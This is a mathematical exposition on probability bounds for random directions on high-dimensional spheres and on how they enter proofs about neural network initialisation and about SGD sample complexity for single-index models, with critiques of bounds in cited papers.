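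The word "height" is also ambiguous. *On the Ramsey-Turán numbers of graphs and hypergraphs* (2011) uses it for the depth h, the distance from the top of the cap to the cutting plane. A cap with h = 0.1 has t = 0.9, and in 100 dimensions its share of the sphere is about 10^−37. Aldaz and Pérez Lázaro write s for the height and t for √(1−s²), so substituting the height for t in their formula gives a wrong result.

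The other common source of error is the dimension. Many geometers write S^d for the sphere in d+1 dimensions. Litvak, Sonnleitner and Szczepanski (2025), for example, use this convention in *Minimal dispersion on the sphere*. They bound the share of the sphere covered by a cap of angular radius φ by ½sin^d φ, and also by sin^d φ/(cos φ·√(2πd)) for caps not too close to a hemisphere. Replacing d by d−1, sin φ by √(1−t²) and cos φ by t converts these to the half-sphere bound and the 1/t bound, with the slightly smaller √(d−1) in place of κ_d.

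If we forget to replace d, the second of their formulas gives 8.6 × 10^−65 at d = 1,000 and t = 0.5, which is below the exact chance of 9.86 × 10^−65 and so isn't an upper bound. The plain exponential bound is loose enough that such mistakes can go unnoticed. Aubrun and colleagues point out that the most cited form of the concentration inequality, from a 1986 book by Milman and Schechtman, is for S^(n+1) and has n in the exponent. That sphere sits in n+2 dimensions, so in our notation the exponent is −(d−2)x²/2.

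Black and So (2026), in *Learning Nearest-Neighbor Maps from Adaptive Queries*, use our d and our height, which they call τ. Their lemma bounds the share by

(1−τ²)^(d/2) / (τ√(πd(1−τ²))).

This bound is the 1/t bound loosened by a factor of about √2 in exchange for a simpler formula. The exponents agree because the extra √(1−τ²) in the denominator turns d/2 into (d−1)/2. The paper applies the bound to a point hidden at random on the sphere. Each unsuccessful nearest-neighbour query rules out at most a cap of height ½, so a learner needs on the order of (4/3)^(d/2) queries. Later in the paper, the random point lies on S^(d−2), and the exponent correctly drops to (d−1)/2.

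By a lemma in *The Exponential Price of Determinism in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Kornowski, 2026), a cap of straight-line radius r covers at most a fraction (2r)^k of the sphere S^k. In our notation k = d−1 and r = √(2−2t), so the bound is (8−8t)^((d−1)/2). It is below 1 only when t > 7/8, which is enough for that paper because its caps are tiny.

He needs an upper bound on the chance that |⟨z, u⟩| ≥ √(1−α²), where z is uniform on S^(d−2), u is fixed, and α is only slightly larger than a small number η. He shows that each of the two caps has radius below 2η, and gets the bound 2(4η)^(d−2). The half-sphere bound, applied in d−1 dimensions, gives ½α^(d−2) for each cap and α^(d−2) for both, which is smaller by a factor of nearly 4 for every dimension. His theorem, that deterministic algorithms need exponentially many queries to find a nearly stationary point of some rough functions,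 holds with either bound, but the smaller one would improve the base of the exponential.

Kornowski keeps the factor 2 for the two-sided event, and leaving it out can make a bound false. For d = 1,000 and t = 0.1, the chance that |T| ≥ t is 0.00154, but the 1/t bound for a single cap is only 0.00083. Omitting the factor is harmless with the plain exponential bound, because the halved form bounds each cap by exp(−dt²/2)/2, so the two caps together have probability at most exp(−dt²/2).

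### From overlaps to other functions of a random direction

The overlap ⟨u, v⟩ is a linear function of u. Proofs about networks also require bounds on quantities that aren't linear in u, such as the largest overlap of u with any of several fixed directions, or the length of a layer's output when its input is a random direction. Lévy's isoperimetric inequality extends the bounds to all nonlinear functions that don't change too fast.

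A function f on the sphere is L-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| is at most L times the distance between x and y. Let M be the median of f, so that f ≤ M on at least half of the sphere and f ≥ M on at least half. Then for d > 2 and any a > 0,

P(f(u) > M + a) ≤ ½exp(−da²/(2L²)).

The proof has three steps.

1. Let A be the set where f ≤ M. It covers at least half of the sphere. Any point within a distance a/L of A has f ≤ M + a, because f can't rise faster than L per unit of distance.
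2. By Lévy's inequality, A enlarged by a/L covers at least as much of the sphere as a hemisphere enlarged by a/L.
3. The points that remain beyond the enlarged hemisphere form a cap, whose edge is at an angle x = a/L above the equator. Its share is at most ½exp(−dx²/2).

Step 3 needs the angle version of the bound because distance here is measured along the surface. Surface distance is never shorter than straight-line distance, so a function that is L-Lipschitz for straight-line distance is also L-Lipschitz for surface distance, and the result covers both. For f(u) = ⟨u, v⟩, L = 1 and M = 0, which gives the halved exponential bound again.

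Step 2 is the hard one, and Aubrun and Szarek know of no simple proof of it. They give a short proof of a weaker result using the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which gives a lower bound on the volume of the set of midpoints between two bodies. Let A be a set that covers half of the sphere, and let B be the set of points at an angle of at least x from A. Joining each set to the centre gives two solid cones. Every midpoint between the cones lies in a ball of radius cos(x/2), so the inequality implies that B covers at most a fraction 2exp(−dx²/4) of the sphere. The exponent is half the one in Lévy's inequality, which can make the bound much weaker. For d = 1,000 and x = 0.1, this bound is 0.16, while Lévy's is 0.0034.

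The mean of f is often easier to calculate than the median. Aubrun and colleagues proved that, for d > 2, the probability that f differs from its mean by a or more, in either direction, is at most exp(−da²/(2L²)). This answers Aubrun and Szarek's question of whether a constant of 1 in front of the exponential is enough for both sides together. Aubrun and colleagues also show that no bound of this form around the mean can have a constant below 1, even for one side. Their example is a function that equals its maximum except in one small region, where it dips. The dip pulls the mean slightly below the maximum, so f is above its mean with probability close to 1.

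Lévy's inequality isn't needed for one neuron and one fixed direction, because the moment proof already gives the same exponent, or for the output of a single ReLU neuron, which depends on u only through one overlap. Suppose the function to be learned depends on ten perpendicular directions in 1,000 dimensions, and we want the length of u's projection onto their span. This length is a 1-Lipschitz function of u, and its typical size is √(10/1000) = 0.1. By Lévy's inequality, the chance that it exceeds its median by another 0.1 is at most 0.0034. The Beta distribution would give the exact probability here. Lévy's inequality also applies to the largest of many overlaps with directions at irregular angles, and to the output length of a layer with given weights, for which there is usually no exact formula.

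The inequality bounds only the spread around M, so M must be calculated separately. The bound also depends on the scale of f. For example, the function √d·⟨u, v⟩ has L = √d, which cancels the d in the exponent. The bound then allows fluctuations of about 1, which matches the function's typical size.

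## From one neuron to a whole layer

If each neuron has a one in 10,000 chance of a large overlap with v, a layer of 10,000 independent neurons will, more often than not, contain at least one neuron with a large overlap. A proof about training usually requires every neuron in the layer to start nearly perpendicular to v, so we have to extend the bounds from one random direction to m of them.

### Bounding every overlap at once

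The union bound does most of the work here: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. For a single neuron, the halved exponential bound gives the two caps around v and −v a combined chance of at most exp(−dt²/2). The sum over m neurons is at most m·exp(−dt²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the usual statement about a layer. With probability at least 1 − δ, all m overlaps with v are at most

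√(2 ln(m/δ)/d)

in size.

For d = 1,000, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, m/δ is a million, its logarithm is 13.8, and the threshold is 0.166. So with probability at least 99%, every neuron's weight vector makes an angle between 80.4° and 99.6° with v. Using the exact probability instead of the exponential bound lowers the threshold to 0.154.

The threshold grows very slowly with m because m appears only inside a logarithm. For a layer of 100 million neurons, the threshold is 0.215. Keeping 10,000 neurons and lowering the failure chance to one in a million gives the same threshold, since m/δ is the same.

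The union bound doesn't require the neurons to be independent, so it also applies to the rows of a random orthogonal matrix, each of which has a uniformly random direction. With 1,000 such rows in 1,000 dimensions and δ = 0.01, all overlaps are at most 0.152 with probability at least 0.99. These overlaps are not independent, because the rows form a full set of perpendicular axes and so the squared overlaps add up to exactly 1.

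The union bound is nearly exact if the neurons are independent. When their separate chances of failure add up to 0.01, the true chance of at least one failure is 0.00995. The bound is loosest when the neurons are copies of one another, because they all fail together. The single-neuron threshold √(2 ln(1/δ)/d), which is 0.096 in the example, would then have been enough.

### How many neurons before one is aligned

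Suppose we want a layer of m neurons to include one that already points roughly towards v, with an overlap of at least t, say t = 0.5. Let p be the share of the sphere in the cap of height t. By the union bound, the chance that the layer contains such a neuron is at most mp, so a layer much narrower than 1/p will almost certainly not have one.

To show that a wide enough layer succeeds, we need independence and a lower bound on p. The chance that m independent neurons all miss the cap is

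(1−p)^m ≤ exp(−mp),

because 1 − p ≤ exp(−p). So m = ln(1/δ)/p neurons are enough for success with probability 1 − δ. In *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces*, Aubrun and Szarek use the same inequality to show that randomly placed caps cover nearly all of the sphere.

One lower bound on p follows from the factorisation of the exact chance. The correction ℓ is at least 1, so

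P(T ≥ t) ≥ (1−t²)^((d−1)/2) / (√(2π)κ_d),

where κ_d is close to √d. This is Aubrun and Szarek's lower bound, which they state for a cap of given angle. It is too small by the factor ℓ, which is at most 1/t.

Ball gives a simpler bound in terms of the cap's straight-line radius r: the share is at least ½(r/2)^(d−1). It holds for every r up to 2, but it decays too fast as d grows. At height 0.5, where r = 1, the bound shrinks by a factor of 2 with each added dimension, while the true share shrinks by a factor of only 1.155.

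Bonnet, Dadush and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotic Bounds on the Combinatorial Diameter of Random Polytopes*, quote a pair of bounds that differ by a factor of 3. Written in terms of height, they are

(1−t²)^((d−1)/2) / (6t√d) ≤ P(T ≥ t) ≤ (1−t²)^((d−1)/2) / (2t√d), for t ≥ 2/√d.

The lower one is better than Aubrun and Szarek's when t is small. At d = 1,000 and t = 0.1 the exact chance is 0.00077, and the two lower bounds are 0.00035 and 0.00008. (The same lemma also states that every cap with t ≤ 2/√d covers at least a twelfth of the sphere. This is false in high dimensions, where the share at t = 2/√d is about 0.023.)

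On average, we must draw 1/p random neurons to get one with an overlap of at least 0.5. The table shows 1/p and the estimates of it from the lower bounds on p.

| Value used for p, with t = 0.5 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0 × 10^7 | 1.0 × 10^64 |
| (1−t²)^((d−1)/2) / (√(2π)κ_d) | 3.8 × 10^7 | 2.0 × 10^64 |
| (1−t²)^((d−1)/2) / (6t√d) | 4.6 × 10^7 | 2.4 × 10^64 |
| ½(r/2)^(d−1), with r = 1 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.1 × 10^301 |

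In 100 dimensions, a layer of 20 million neurons has a 63% chance of containing an aligned one, and a layer of about 90 million has a 99% chance. In 1,000 dimensions, a similar chance would require about 10^64 neurons, far more than the roughly 10^50 atoms in the Earth. The required number grows tenfold with every 16 added dimensions.

An overlap of a few times 1/√d is much easier to get. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) proves that for any constant C, one random neuron has an overlap of at least C/√d with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero as d grows. The proof uses T = g₁/|g|, where g is a Gaussian vector. If g₁ ≥ 2C and |g| ≤ 2√d, then T ≥ C/√d. The condition on |g| fails with exponentially small probability, and a lower bound on the Gaussian tail shows that g₁ ≥ 2C has at least a constant positive probability. For C = 2, the chance is about 0.023 in high dimensions,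 so 200 independent neurons include at least one with an overlap above 2/√d about 99% of the time.

The results so far apply to one direction v, fixed in advance. A much wider layer almost certainly has a neuron within 60° of every direction, even one picked after looking at the weights. Bonnet and colleagues prove a bound showing that, for d = 100, about 4 × 10^11 random neurons are enough, some 20,000 times as many as for a single fixed direction.

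### The largest overlap in a layer

The largest overlap in a layer is roughly the t at which we expect one neuron in the cap, so that mp = 1. If we approximate p by exp(−dt²/2), this gives

largest overlap ≈ √(2 ln m/d).

For d = 1,000 and m = 10,000, the formula gives a largest overlap of 0.136, while the exact probability gives a median of 0.120. The formula's value is higher because it leaves out the factor 1/(t√(2πd)), whose effect fades slowly as ln m grows.

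The formula breaks down when m is exponentially large in d. At d = 100 it exceeds 1 once m passes e^50, about 5 × 10^21, and no overlap can be larger than 1. The remedy is to use the right rate, (1−t²)^((d−1)/2) = 1/m, which gives

largest overlap ≈ √(1 − m^(−2/(d−1))).

This stays below 1 for every m. At d = 100 and m = e^50 it gives 0.80, close to the t of about 0.78 at which mp = 1. When ln m is much smaller than d, m^(−2/(d−1)) is close to 1 − 2 ln m/d, so this reduces to the first formula.

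### Several fixed directions, and subspaces

Proofs often require the neurons to be nearly perpendicular to many directions at once. With m neurons and K fixed directions there are mK overlaps, and by the union bound all of them are at most √(2 ln(mK/δ)/d) in absolute value with probability at least 1 − δ.

The fixed directions are often the d coordinate axes. A neuron's overlap with an axis is one of its weights divided by the length of its weight vector, so the result bounds every weight in the layer relative to that length. For d = 1,000, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, there are ten million overlaps, but the threshold rises only from 0.166 to 0.204.

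Two papers on learning an XOR pattern, in which the class depends on whether two features have the same sign, use bounds of this kind. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) shows that if each weight vector starts with length θ, then with high probability no weight in the layer is larger than a constant times θ√(ln d/d). *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a bound of the same order for its network's weights. These bounds can use ln d in place of ln(md) when m is at most a fixed power of d, because ln(md) is then at most a constant times ln d.

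A sum over the whole layer can be much more predictable than its terms, so a bound on the worst neuron doesn't give a sharp value for it. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* also estimates such a sum, adding up the overlaps of the neurons that lean towards a given target direction, each multiplied by the size of its output weight, which is also θ. The total is about m times a quantity of order θ²/√d, and its random variation is only of order √m times that quantity. The groups of neurons leaning towards different targets therefore start out balanced to within a relative error of order 1/√m.

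We can also look for a different well-aligned neuron for each of several directions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) analyses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to separate the activity inside a language model into many distinct features. It shows that if the autoencoder has M neurons and there are n feature directions, then with high probability each feature has its own neuron whose overlap with it is at least about √(2 ln(M/n)/d). The ratio M/n appears because we can divide the neurons into n groups of M/n, assign one group to each feature, and take the best neuron in each group.

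The same lemma bounds each chosen neuron's overlap with every other feature by about √2·√(2 ln n/d). Together, the two bounds guarantee that a neuron overlaps most with its own feature only when M/n > n², or M > n³. For 100 features, that is a million neurons. The neurons may well be sorted correctly at smaller widths, but these bounds don't prove it.

If the function to be learned depends on r perpendicular directions, the relevant quantity is often the length of a neuron's projection onto the subspace they span. The squared length averages exactly r/d, so the typical length is about √(r/d). By Frankl and Maehara's theorem, the squared length follows a Beta(r/2, (d−r)/2) distribution.

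The mean length is at most √(r/d), because the square of a mean is never larger than the mean of the square. The concentration inequality around the mean for 1-Lipschitz functions, combined with the union bound, then gives the result for a layer. With probability at least 1 − δ, every neuron has a projection no longer than

√(r/d) + √(2 ln(m/δ)/d).

For r = 10 and the usual d, m and δ, this bound is 0.100 + 0.166 = 0.266, while the Beta distribution gives 0.215. A cruder method bounds each of the ten overlaps by 0.180 and combines them, which only shows that the length is at most 0.57. That figure is larger because the method allows for a neuron with a large overlap in all ten directions at once, which is far rarer than a large overlap in one.

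The part of u outside the subspace then has almost full length. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* sets aside three special coordinates and shows that the other d−3 coordinates of a neuron together have length θ, up to a relative error of order √(ln d/d). The true error is smaller, of order ln d/d, because the length in the three special coordinates enters through its square.

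### Every pair of neurons

Neurons in a layer also affect one another during training, and how much depends partly on the angles between them. The overlap of two independent neurons has the same distribution as T. A layer of N neurons has N(N−1)/2 pairs, and the union bound over all of them shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every pairwise overlap is at most

√(2 ln(N²/(2δ))/d).

For 10,000 neurons in 1,000 dimensions and δ = 0.01, this is 0.211.

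We can also fix the largest overlap we will accept, ε, and ask how many random vectors we can draw. The expected number of pairs with a larger overlap is below ½N²·exp(−dε²/2). If

N = exp(dε²/4),

this is ½, so at least half of the time there are no such pairs. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.2 the exponent is 10, and N is about 22,000. That is 22 times as many vectors as there are dimensions, with every pair between 78.5° and 101.5° apart. If we want a 99% chance instead of 50%, N drops to about 3,100.

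The actual number for even odds is about 90,000. To calculate it, we need to know how the overlaps depend on one another. The overlaps of u₁ with u₂ and of u₁ with u₃ are independent, because once we fix u₁, the vectors u₂ and u₃ are separate draws. But the three overlaps among u₁, u₂ and u₃ are not jointly independent, because if u₂ and u₃ are both very close to u₁, they must be close to each other.

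Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that pairwise independence is enough for the largest of the N²/2 overlaps to behave almost as if all of them were independent. They prove that if λ is the expected number of pairs with overlap above t, the chance of having no such pair is exp(−λ), with an error of order at most λ²/N.

They also show that if N grows exponentially with d, so that (ln N)/d tends to a constant β, the largest overlap tends to √(1 − e^(−4β)). This is the formula for the largest overlap in a layer, with N² in place of m. For 10,000 neurons in 1,000 dimensions it gives 0.190. A more precise limit law in the same paper gives a median of 0.174.

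The formula exp(dε²/4) can underestimate how many nearly perpendicular vectors exist in moderate dimensions. The d coordinate axes are always exactly perpendicular, and the formula gives more than d random vectors only when ε is above √(4 ln d/d), which is 0.166 at d = 1,000. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, considers dimensions such as 768, which many language models use, because these models seem to store different concepts as nearly perpendicular directions. For d = 768 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives only 7 random vectors, but Luisto estimates that about 10³ to 10⁵ nearly perpendicular vectors are achievable in practice.

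The upper limits on this number are loose. Luisto gets a limit of about 10^134 for d = 768 and ε = 0.1 by comparing the area of the sphere with the area of non-overlapping caps. For exactly perpendicular vectors, the same method gives a limit of 10^116, although the true maximum is 768.

An exercise in *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces* shows that if ε < 1/√d, any set of vectors whose pairwise overlaps are at most ε, random or not, has at most d/(1−dε²) members. At half the typical overlap, ε = 1/(2√d), the limit is 4d/3. Exponentially large sets therefore exist only if we accept overlaps above the typical size.

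*Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits Kainen and Kůrková with discovering exponentially large sets of nearly perpendicular vectors in 1993, though Frankl and Maehara had already proved in 1990 that exponentially many lines can be nearly perpendicular to one another. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) estimates how large a random set of vectors can be while its members are still nearly perpendicular to one another with a given probability.

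### The starting event in published proofs

Once training starts, the directions of the weights are no longer uniform on the sphere. To avoid tracking their distribution, researchers usually list inequalities about the starting weights, show that all of them hold with high probability, and use only these inequalities from then on. We call this list the starting event.

Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, give a clear example. They train a sum of m ReLU neurons, on Gaussian inputs, to copy a single ReLU neuron with weight vector v. The starting weights are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Their starting event has two parts:

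- every weight vector has a length between ½σ√d and 2σ√d
- every weight vector makes an angle between 60° and 120° with v

Both conditions hold with probability at least 1 − δ if d is at least a constant times ln(m/δ). The angle condition is the same as |T| ≤ ½, which follows by dividing two bounds: |⟨w, v⟩|/|v| is at most ¼σ√d, and |w| is at least ½σ√d. The chance that one neuron violates the first bound is at most 2exp(−d/32), and a union bound over the neurons finishes the proof.

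This argument is simple but requires a larger d than necessary. Their constants require d to be at least about 43 ln(3m/δ), which is 637 for m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01. Applying the exponential bound directly to T at t = ½ gives the angle condition once d ≥ 8 ln(m/δ), which is 111 for the same m and δ. The looser constants don't affect their theorem, which needs only the logarithmic growth.

The upper limit of 120° is there because a neuron pointing directly away from v learns nothing at first. While all the weights are tiny, each step of gradient descent moves a neuron at angle θ from v by an amount proportional to

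|v| sin θ · u + (π−θ)v,

where u is the neuron's direction and θ is in radians. At θ = π both terms are zero. At 120° or less, the second term has length at least π|v|/3, so every neuron turns towards v.

Xu and Du say that the analysis after this lemma is deterministic. It has three phases, in which the neurons align with v, then grow, then converge. The loss after T steps shrinks like 1/T³, whereas with a single neuron it shrinks exponentially.

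The starting event is by far the mildest assumption in the proof. The deterministic part requires σ to be at most of order m^(−4226)|v|/√d, which is too small to represent in double precision even for two neurons.

Some proofs need only a one-sided condition. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) train both layers of a network to learn a linear function β⟨v, x⟩. A neuron should end up pointing along v if its output weight a starts positive, and along −v if a starts negative. They assume that every neuron has s·⟨u, v⟩ ≥ −½, where s is the sign of a, so a neuron may start on the wrong side, but not too far.

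The reason for −½ is easy to check. Early in training, the part of the neuron that grows is

G = (|a| + s⟨w, v⟩)/2,

and it has to start out positive. They choose |a| and |w| between q and 1.25q for some small q. In the worst case |a| = q and s⟨w, v⟩ = −½ · 1.25q, which gives G = 3q/16.

Tsikouras and colleagues give a rule that samples the weights without using v and meets this condition and their other assumptions with probability at least 1 − γ, provided that d is at least of order ln(m/γ) and m is at least of order ln(1/γ). For uniformly random directions, the one-sided condition fails for at least one neuron with probability at most ½m·exp(−d/8), so 105 dimensions are enough when m = 10,000 and γ = 0.01. The bound on m is needed because the starting event also requires each sign of output weight to occur in at least a quarter of the neurons. With random signs, this requirement fails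 with probability at most 2exp(−m/8).

The event can also include a bound on the overlaps between neurons. *Guided by the Experts* (2025) studies a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to a weighted combination of smaller networks. Its lemma on initialisation covers the lengths of two families of m random vectors, their coordinates along several fixed directions, and the inner products of all pairs. The pairwise bound is of order √(ln(m/δ)/d). The paper also assumes that d is at least of order (m⁴/δ²)·ln(m/δ), so each inner product is at most of order δ/m². The sum of one vector's inner products with all the others is then at most of order δ/m.

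Such a large d is a strong assumption, because the input dimension must be far larger than the width. For 100 neurons, m⁴ is 100 million. By contrast, a proof that needs only angles between 60° and 120° can work for a width exponential in d.

The starting event doesn't cover other sources of randomness, such as the choice of training examples. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* lists separate high-probability events for the initial weights, for quantities that arise during training, and for a new test input. The theorem of Tsikouras and colleagues holds for any initial weights that satisfy its assumption, and the remaining failure probability δ comes from the training set and the order of the examples. By the union bound, the initial weights satisfy the assumption and training succeeds with probability at least 1 − γ − δ.

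## How long one neuron takes to find its target direction

A neuron that starts nearly perpendicular to the target direction v has to turn towards v before it can learn anything. In 1,000 dimensions, this may take about a thousand, a million or a billion examples, depending on the function to be learned. Theorists usually calculate these times for a single neuron and the simplest kind of target that has a hidden direction.

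### The single-index model

In a single-index model, the input x is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and its label is

y = σ(⟨v, x⟩) + noise,

where σ is a fixed function and v is an unknown unit vector. The label depends on x only through one number, ⟨v, x⟩. The learner is one neuron, σ(⟨u, x⟩), with the same σ and a weight vector u that we keep at length 1. To learn the target, the neuron has to turn u towards v. We write s for the overlap ⟨u, v⟩ during training, so s starts at the random value T, which is typically about 1/√d in size.

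The average squared error over all inputs depends only on s, and we can calculate it with the Hermite polynomials, the first three of which are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. They are the coefficients in the expansion

exp(rz − r²/2) = Σ rʲ Heⱼ(z)/j!.

The numbers a = ⟨u, x⟩ and b = ⟨v, x⟩ are standard Gaussians with correlation s, and so

E exp(ra − r²/2) exp(qb − q²/2) = exp(rqs).

Comparing the coefficients of each power of r and q shows that the average of Heᵢ(a)Heⱼ(b) is j!·sʲ if i = j, and zero otherwise. If we write σ as a sum of terms cⱼHeⱼ/√(j!), the average loss is therefore

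2 Σ cⱼ²(1 − sʲ) + a constant from the noise.

The information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which cⱼ is not zero. It is the order of the first term that makes the loss fall as s rises from zero.

- The ReLU has k = 1, because c₁ = ½. The sigmoid and the straight line σ(z) = z also have k = 1.
- The functions z² and |z| have k = 2. Recovering v from such labels is called phase retrieval, a problem that comes up in X-ray crystallography.
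- The function z³ − 3z has k = 3.

A small change to σ can change k. The function z³ has k = 1 because the average of z · z³ is 3. Subtracting 3z makes this average zero, and z³ − 3z has k = 3.

If σ has only one Hermite term, of degree k, the loss is 2(1 − sᵏ). At a starting value of s = 1/√1000, the loss is lower than at s = 0 by 3.2% for k = 1, 0.1% for k = 2 and 0.003% for k = 3. Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, compare the landscape for k = 2 to a flat golf course with a single hole. In that case, the loss at s = 0 curves downwards along v and is flat in the other d − 1 directions.

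If the neuron uses a different function from the target, the product of their jth Hermite coefficients replaces cⱼ². A ReLU neuron without an added constant has a third coefficient of zero, so on the target z³ − 3z its average loss doesn't depend on s, and it never finds v. If the first non-zero product is negative, the loss rises as s increases from zero, so training pushes the neuron back towards the equator.

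### Escape without noise

Gradient flow is an idealised form of training in which u moves continuously downhill on the average loss. The gradient of a function of s = ⟨u, v⟩ points along v. Keeping u on the sphere removes the part along u and leaves a multiple of v − su, whose inner product with v is 1 − s². The overlap therefore grows at a rate proportional to

s^(k−1)(1 − s²).

We choose the unit of time so that the constant is 1. We then solve for the time s takes to grow from 1/√d to ½, ignoring the factor 1 − s² because it is close to 1 for most of that time.

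- For k = 1, s grows at a constant speed and needs a time of about ½ in any dimension.
- For k = 2, s grows exponentially, as e^τ/√d at time τ, and needs a time of ln(√d/2).
- For k ≥ 3, the time is (d^((k−2)/2) − 2^(k−2))/(k−2), which is of order d^((k−2)/2).

When k = 3, the neuron spends half of this time getting from 1/√d to 2/√d.

### Escape with one new example per step

In online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step draws a new example, moves u against the gradient of the loss on that example with step size η, and rescales u to length 1. Each example is used only once, so the number of steps equals the number of samples.

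The gradient on one example is a multiple of x, so its length is about √d, and almost all of it is in directions that have nothing to do with v. Each step changes s in three ways:

1. The average gradient raises s by about ηs^(k−1).
2. The random part of the gradient has a component of size about 1 along v, with either sign. Over n steps, these random kicks add up to about η√n.
3. The sideways movement stretches u to a length of about √(1 + η²d), and rescaling it shrinks s by a fraction of about η²d/2.

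For s to grow, the first effect must be larger than the third, which requires η < 2s^(k−2)/d. For k = 1 and k = 2, a step size of about 1/d satisfies this throughout. For k ≥ 3, the upper limit on η is smallest at the start, when s is about 1/√d, which gives a step size of about d^(−k/2).

The number of samples is the gradient-flow time divided by the step size. This is of order d for k = 1, d log d for k = 2, and d^((k−2)/2) · d^(k/2) = d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3. For d = 1,000, with all constants set to 1, the numbers are:

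| k | Gradient-flow time to s = ½ | Step size | Samples | Growth with d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 1/1,000 | 470 | d |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1/1,000 | 2,800 | d log d |
| 3 | 29.6 | 1/31,600 | 940,000 | d² |
| 4 | 498 | 1/1,000,000 | 500 million | d³ |

The random kicks must also add up to less than the starting overlap, or they could carry the neuron back across the equator. For k = 1 and k ≥ 3, their total size η√n is about 1/√d, the same order as the starting overlap, so making η smaller by a constant factor is enough. For k = 2, η√n is larger than 1/√d by a factor of √(log d). To rule out a crossing in this case, a proof has to make η smaller by a factor of log d, which raises the number of samples to d(log d)².

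The constants can matter. For phase retrieval with σ(z) = z², Arnaboldi and colleagues derive an exact equation for the overlap in the limit of large d. Solving it for d = 1,000, with no label noise and the best constant step size, gives about 17,000 samples, six times the number in the table. They also calculate that random fluctuations do not help the neuron escape.

Changing the step size during training doesn't improve the exponent. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, choose the best η at every moment, which makes s grow by about s^(2k−3)/(2d) per sample. If the neuron starts from an overlap s₀, the number of samples for k ≥ 3 is then about

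d / ((k−2) · s₀^(2(k−2))),

and s₀ = 1/√d gives d^(k−1)/(k−2). (The paper prints the exponent of s₀ as −2(k−1), which would give dᵏ. The exponent −2(k−2) gives the d^(k−1) that the paper states.) This formula also shows how much a better start is worth.

### The theorems of Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath

*Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced the information exponent and gave the first rigorous version of these counts. Its results cover any problem with one hidden direction that meets two assumptions. The first is that the average loss depends only on s and strictly decreases as s goes from 0 to 1. The second is that the noise in the gradient on a single example has bounded variance along v and, apart from rare exceptions, a total length of order √d at most. Neither assumption requires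 the loss to be convex.

The first theorem shows that online SGD with a suitable step size ends with an overlap that tends to 1 if the number of samples grows faster than d for k = 1, d(log d)² for k = 2, or d^(k−1)(log d)² for k ≥ 3.

The second theorem states that if the number of samples grows more slowly than d, d log d or d^(k−1) respectively, the largest overlap at any point in training tends to 0. The neuron then fails to achieve even weak recovery, which means an overlap above some constant that doesn't shrink with d. For k ≥ 3, this theorem restricts the step size to about 1/√(nd) for n samples. If we allow any step size up to order 1/d, the paper's argument rules out success only up to about d^(k/2) samples. This is why the paper gives a requirement of order d^(3/2) when discussing z³ − 3z, while the theorem gives d².

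They call the time before weak recovery the search phase and the time after it the descent phase. For k ≥ 2, the search uses almost all of the data. Once s reaches ½, for example, the loss is no longer flat, and the rate of progress depends little on k. They state that the descent takes a number of samples proportional to d, which needs a step size of about 1/d. Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig (2023), in *On Single Index Models Beyond Gaussian Data*, raise the step size to this level after the search and prove similar sample counts for both phases with some non-Gaussian inputs. If we keep the search's small step size for k ≥ 3, the descent takes about d^(k/2) samples, which is still a vanishing share of the search's d^(k−1).

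Ben Arous and colleagues ran simulations in 3,000 dimensions. They trained the neuron from random starts on 300,000 samples for σ(z) = z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z. In both cases the neuron stayed near the equator for most of the samples, and the four runs escaped at quite different times. When the neuron started with an overlap of 0.5, it needed far fewer samples for z³ − 3z. 1.5 million were more than enough for either function, and the runs stayed close to the curve predicted from the average loss.

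### Starting in the right half of the sphere

The success theorem assumes that the neuron starts with s ≥ 0, which has a probability of ½. Whether this matters depends on k.

If σ is an even function, such as z², the sign of the starting overlap makes no difference. For k = 1, the average gradient pushes s upwards at a constant rate, so a slightly negative overlap rises through zero and keeps increasing.

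The difficult case is when k is odd and at least 3. The growth rate s^(k−1) is positive on both sides of zero, so a neuron with a negative overlap moves up towards the equator but slows down as it approaches. For k = 3, gradient flow started at −1/√d has an overlap of −1/(√d + τ) at time τ, which never reaches zero. In real training, noise in the updates could carry the neuron across. Ben Arous and colleagues expect similar results for all starts if one also assumes that the noise along v isn't too small. Without such an assumption, a neuron exactly on the equator could stay there forever.

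An easy remedy is to train two neurons separately, one from u and one from −u. Their initial overlaps with v are T and −T, so one of them always has the correct sign.

### Methods that provide a better start

The simplest way to get a larger starting overlap is to draw many random starts. For d = 1,000, a random direction has a 0.000768 chance of an overlap of at least 0.1, so it takes about 1,300 draws on average to get one, and about 6,000 draws for a 99% chance of getting at least one. By the formula above, starting at an overlap of 0.1 reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about 10^(k−2) for k ≥ 3, so k = 3 takes about 100,000 samples instead of a million. For k = 2, the reduction is only about 40%.

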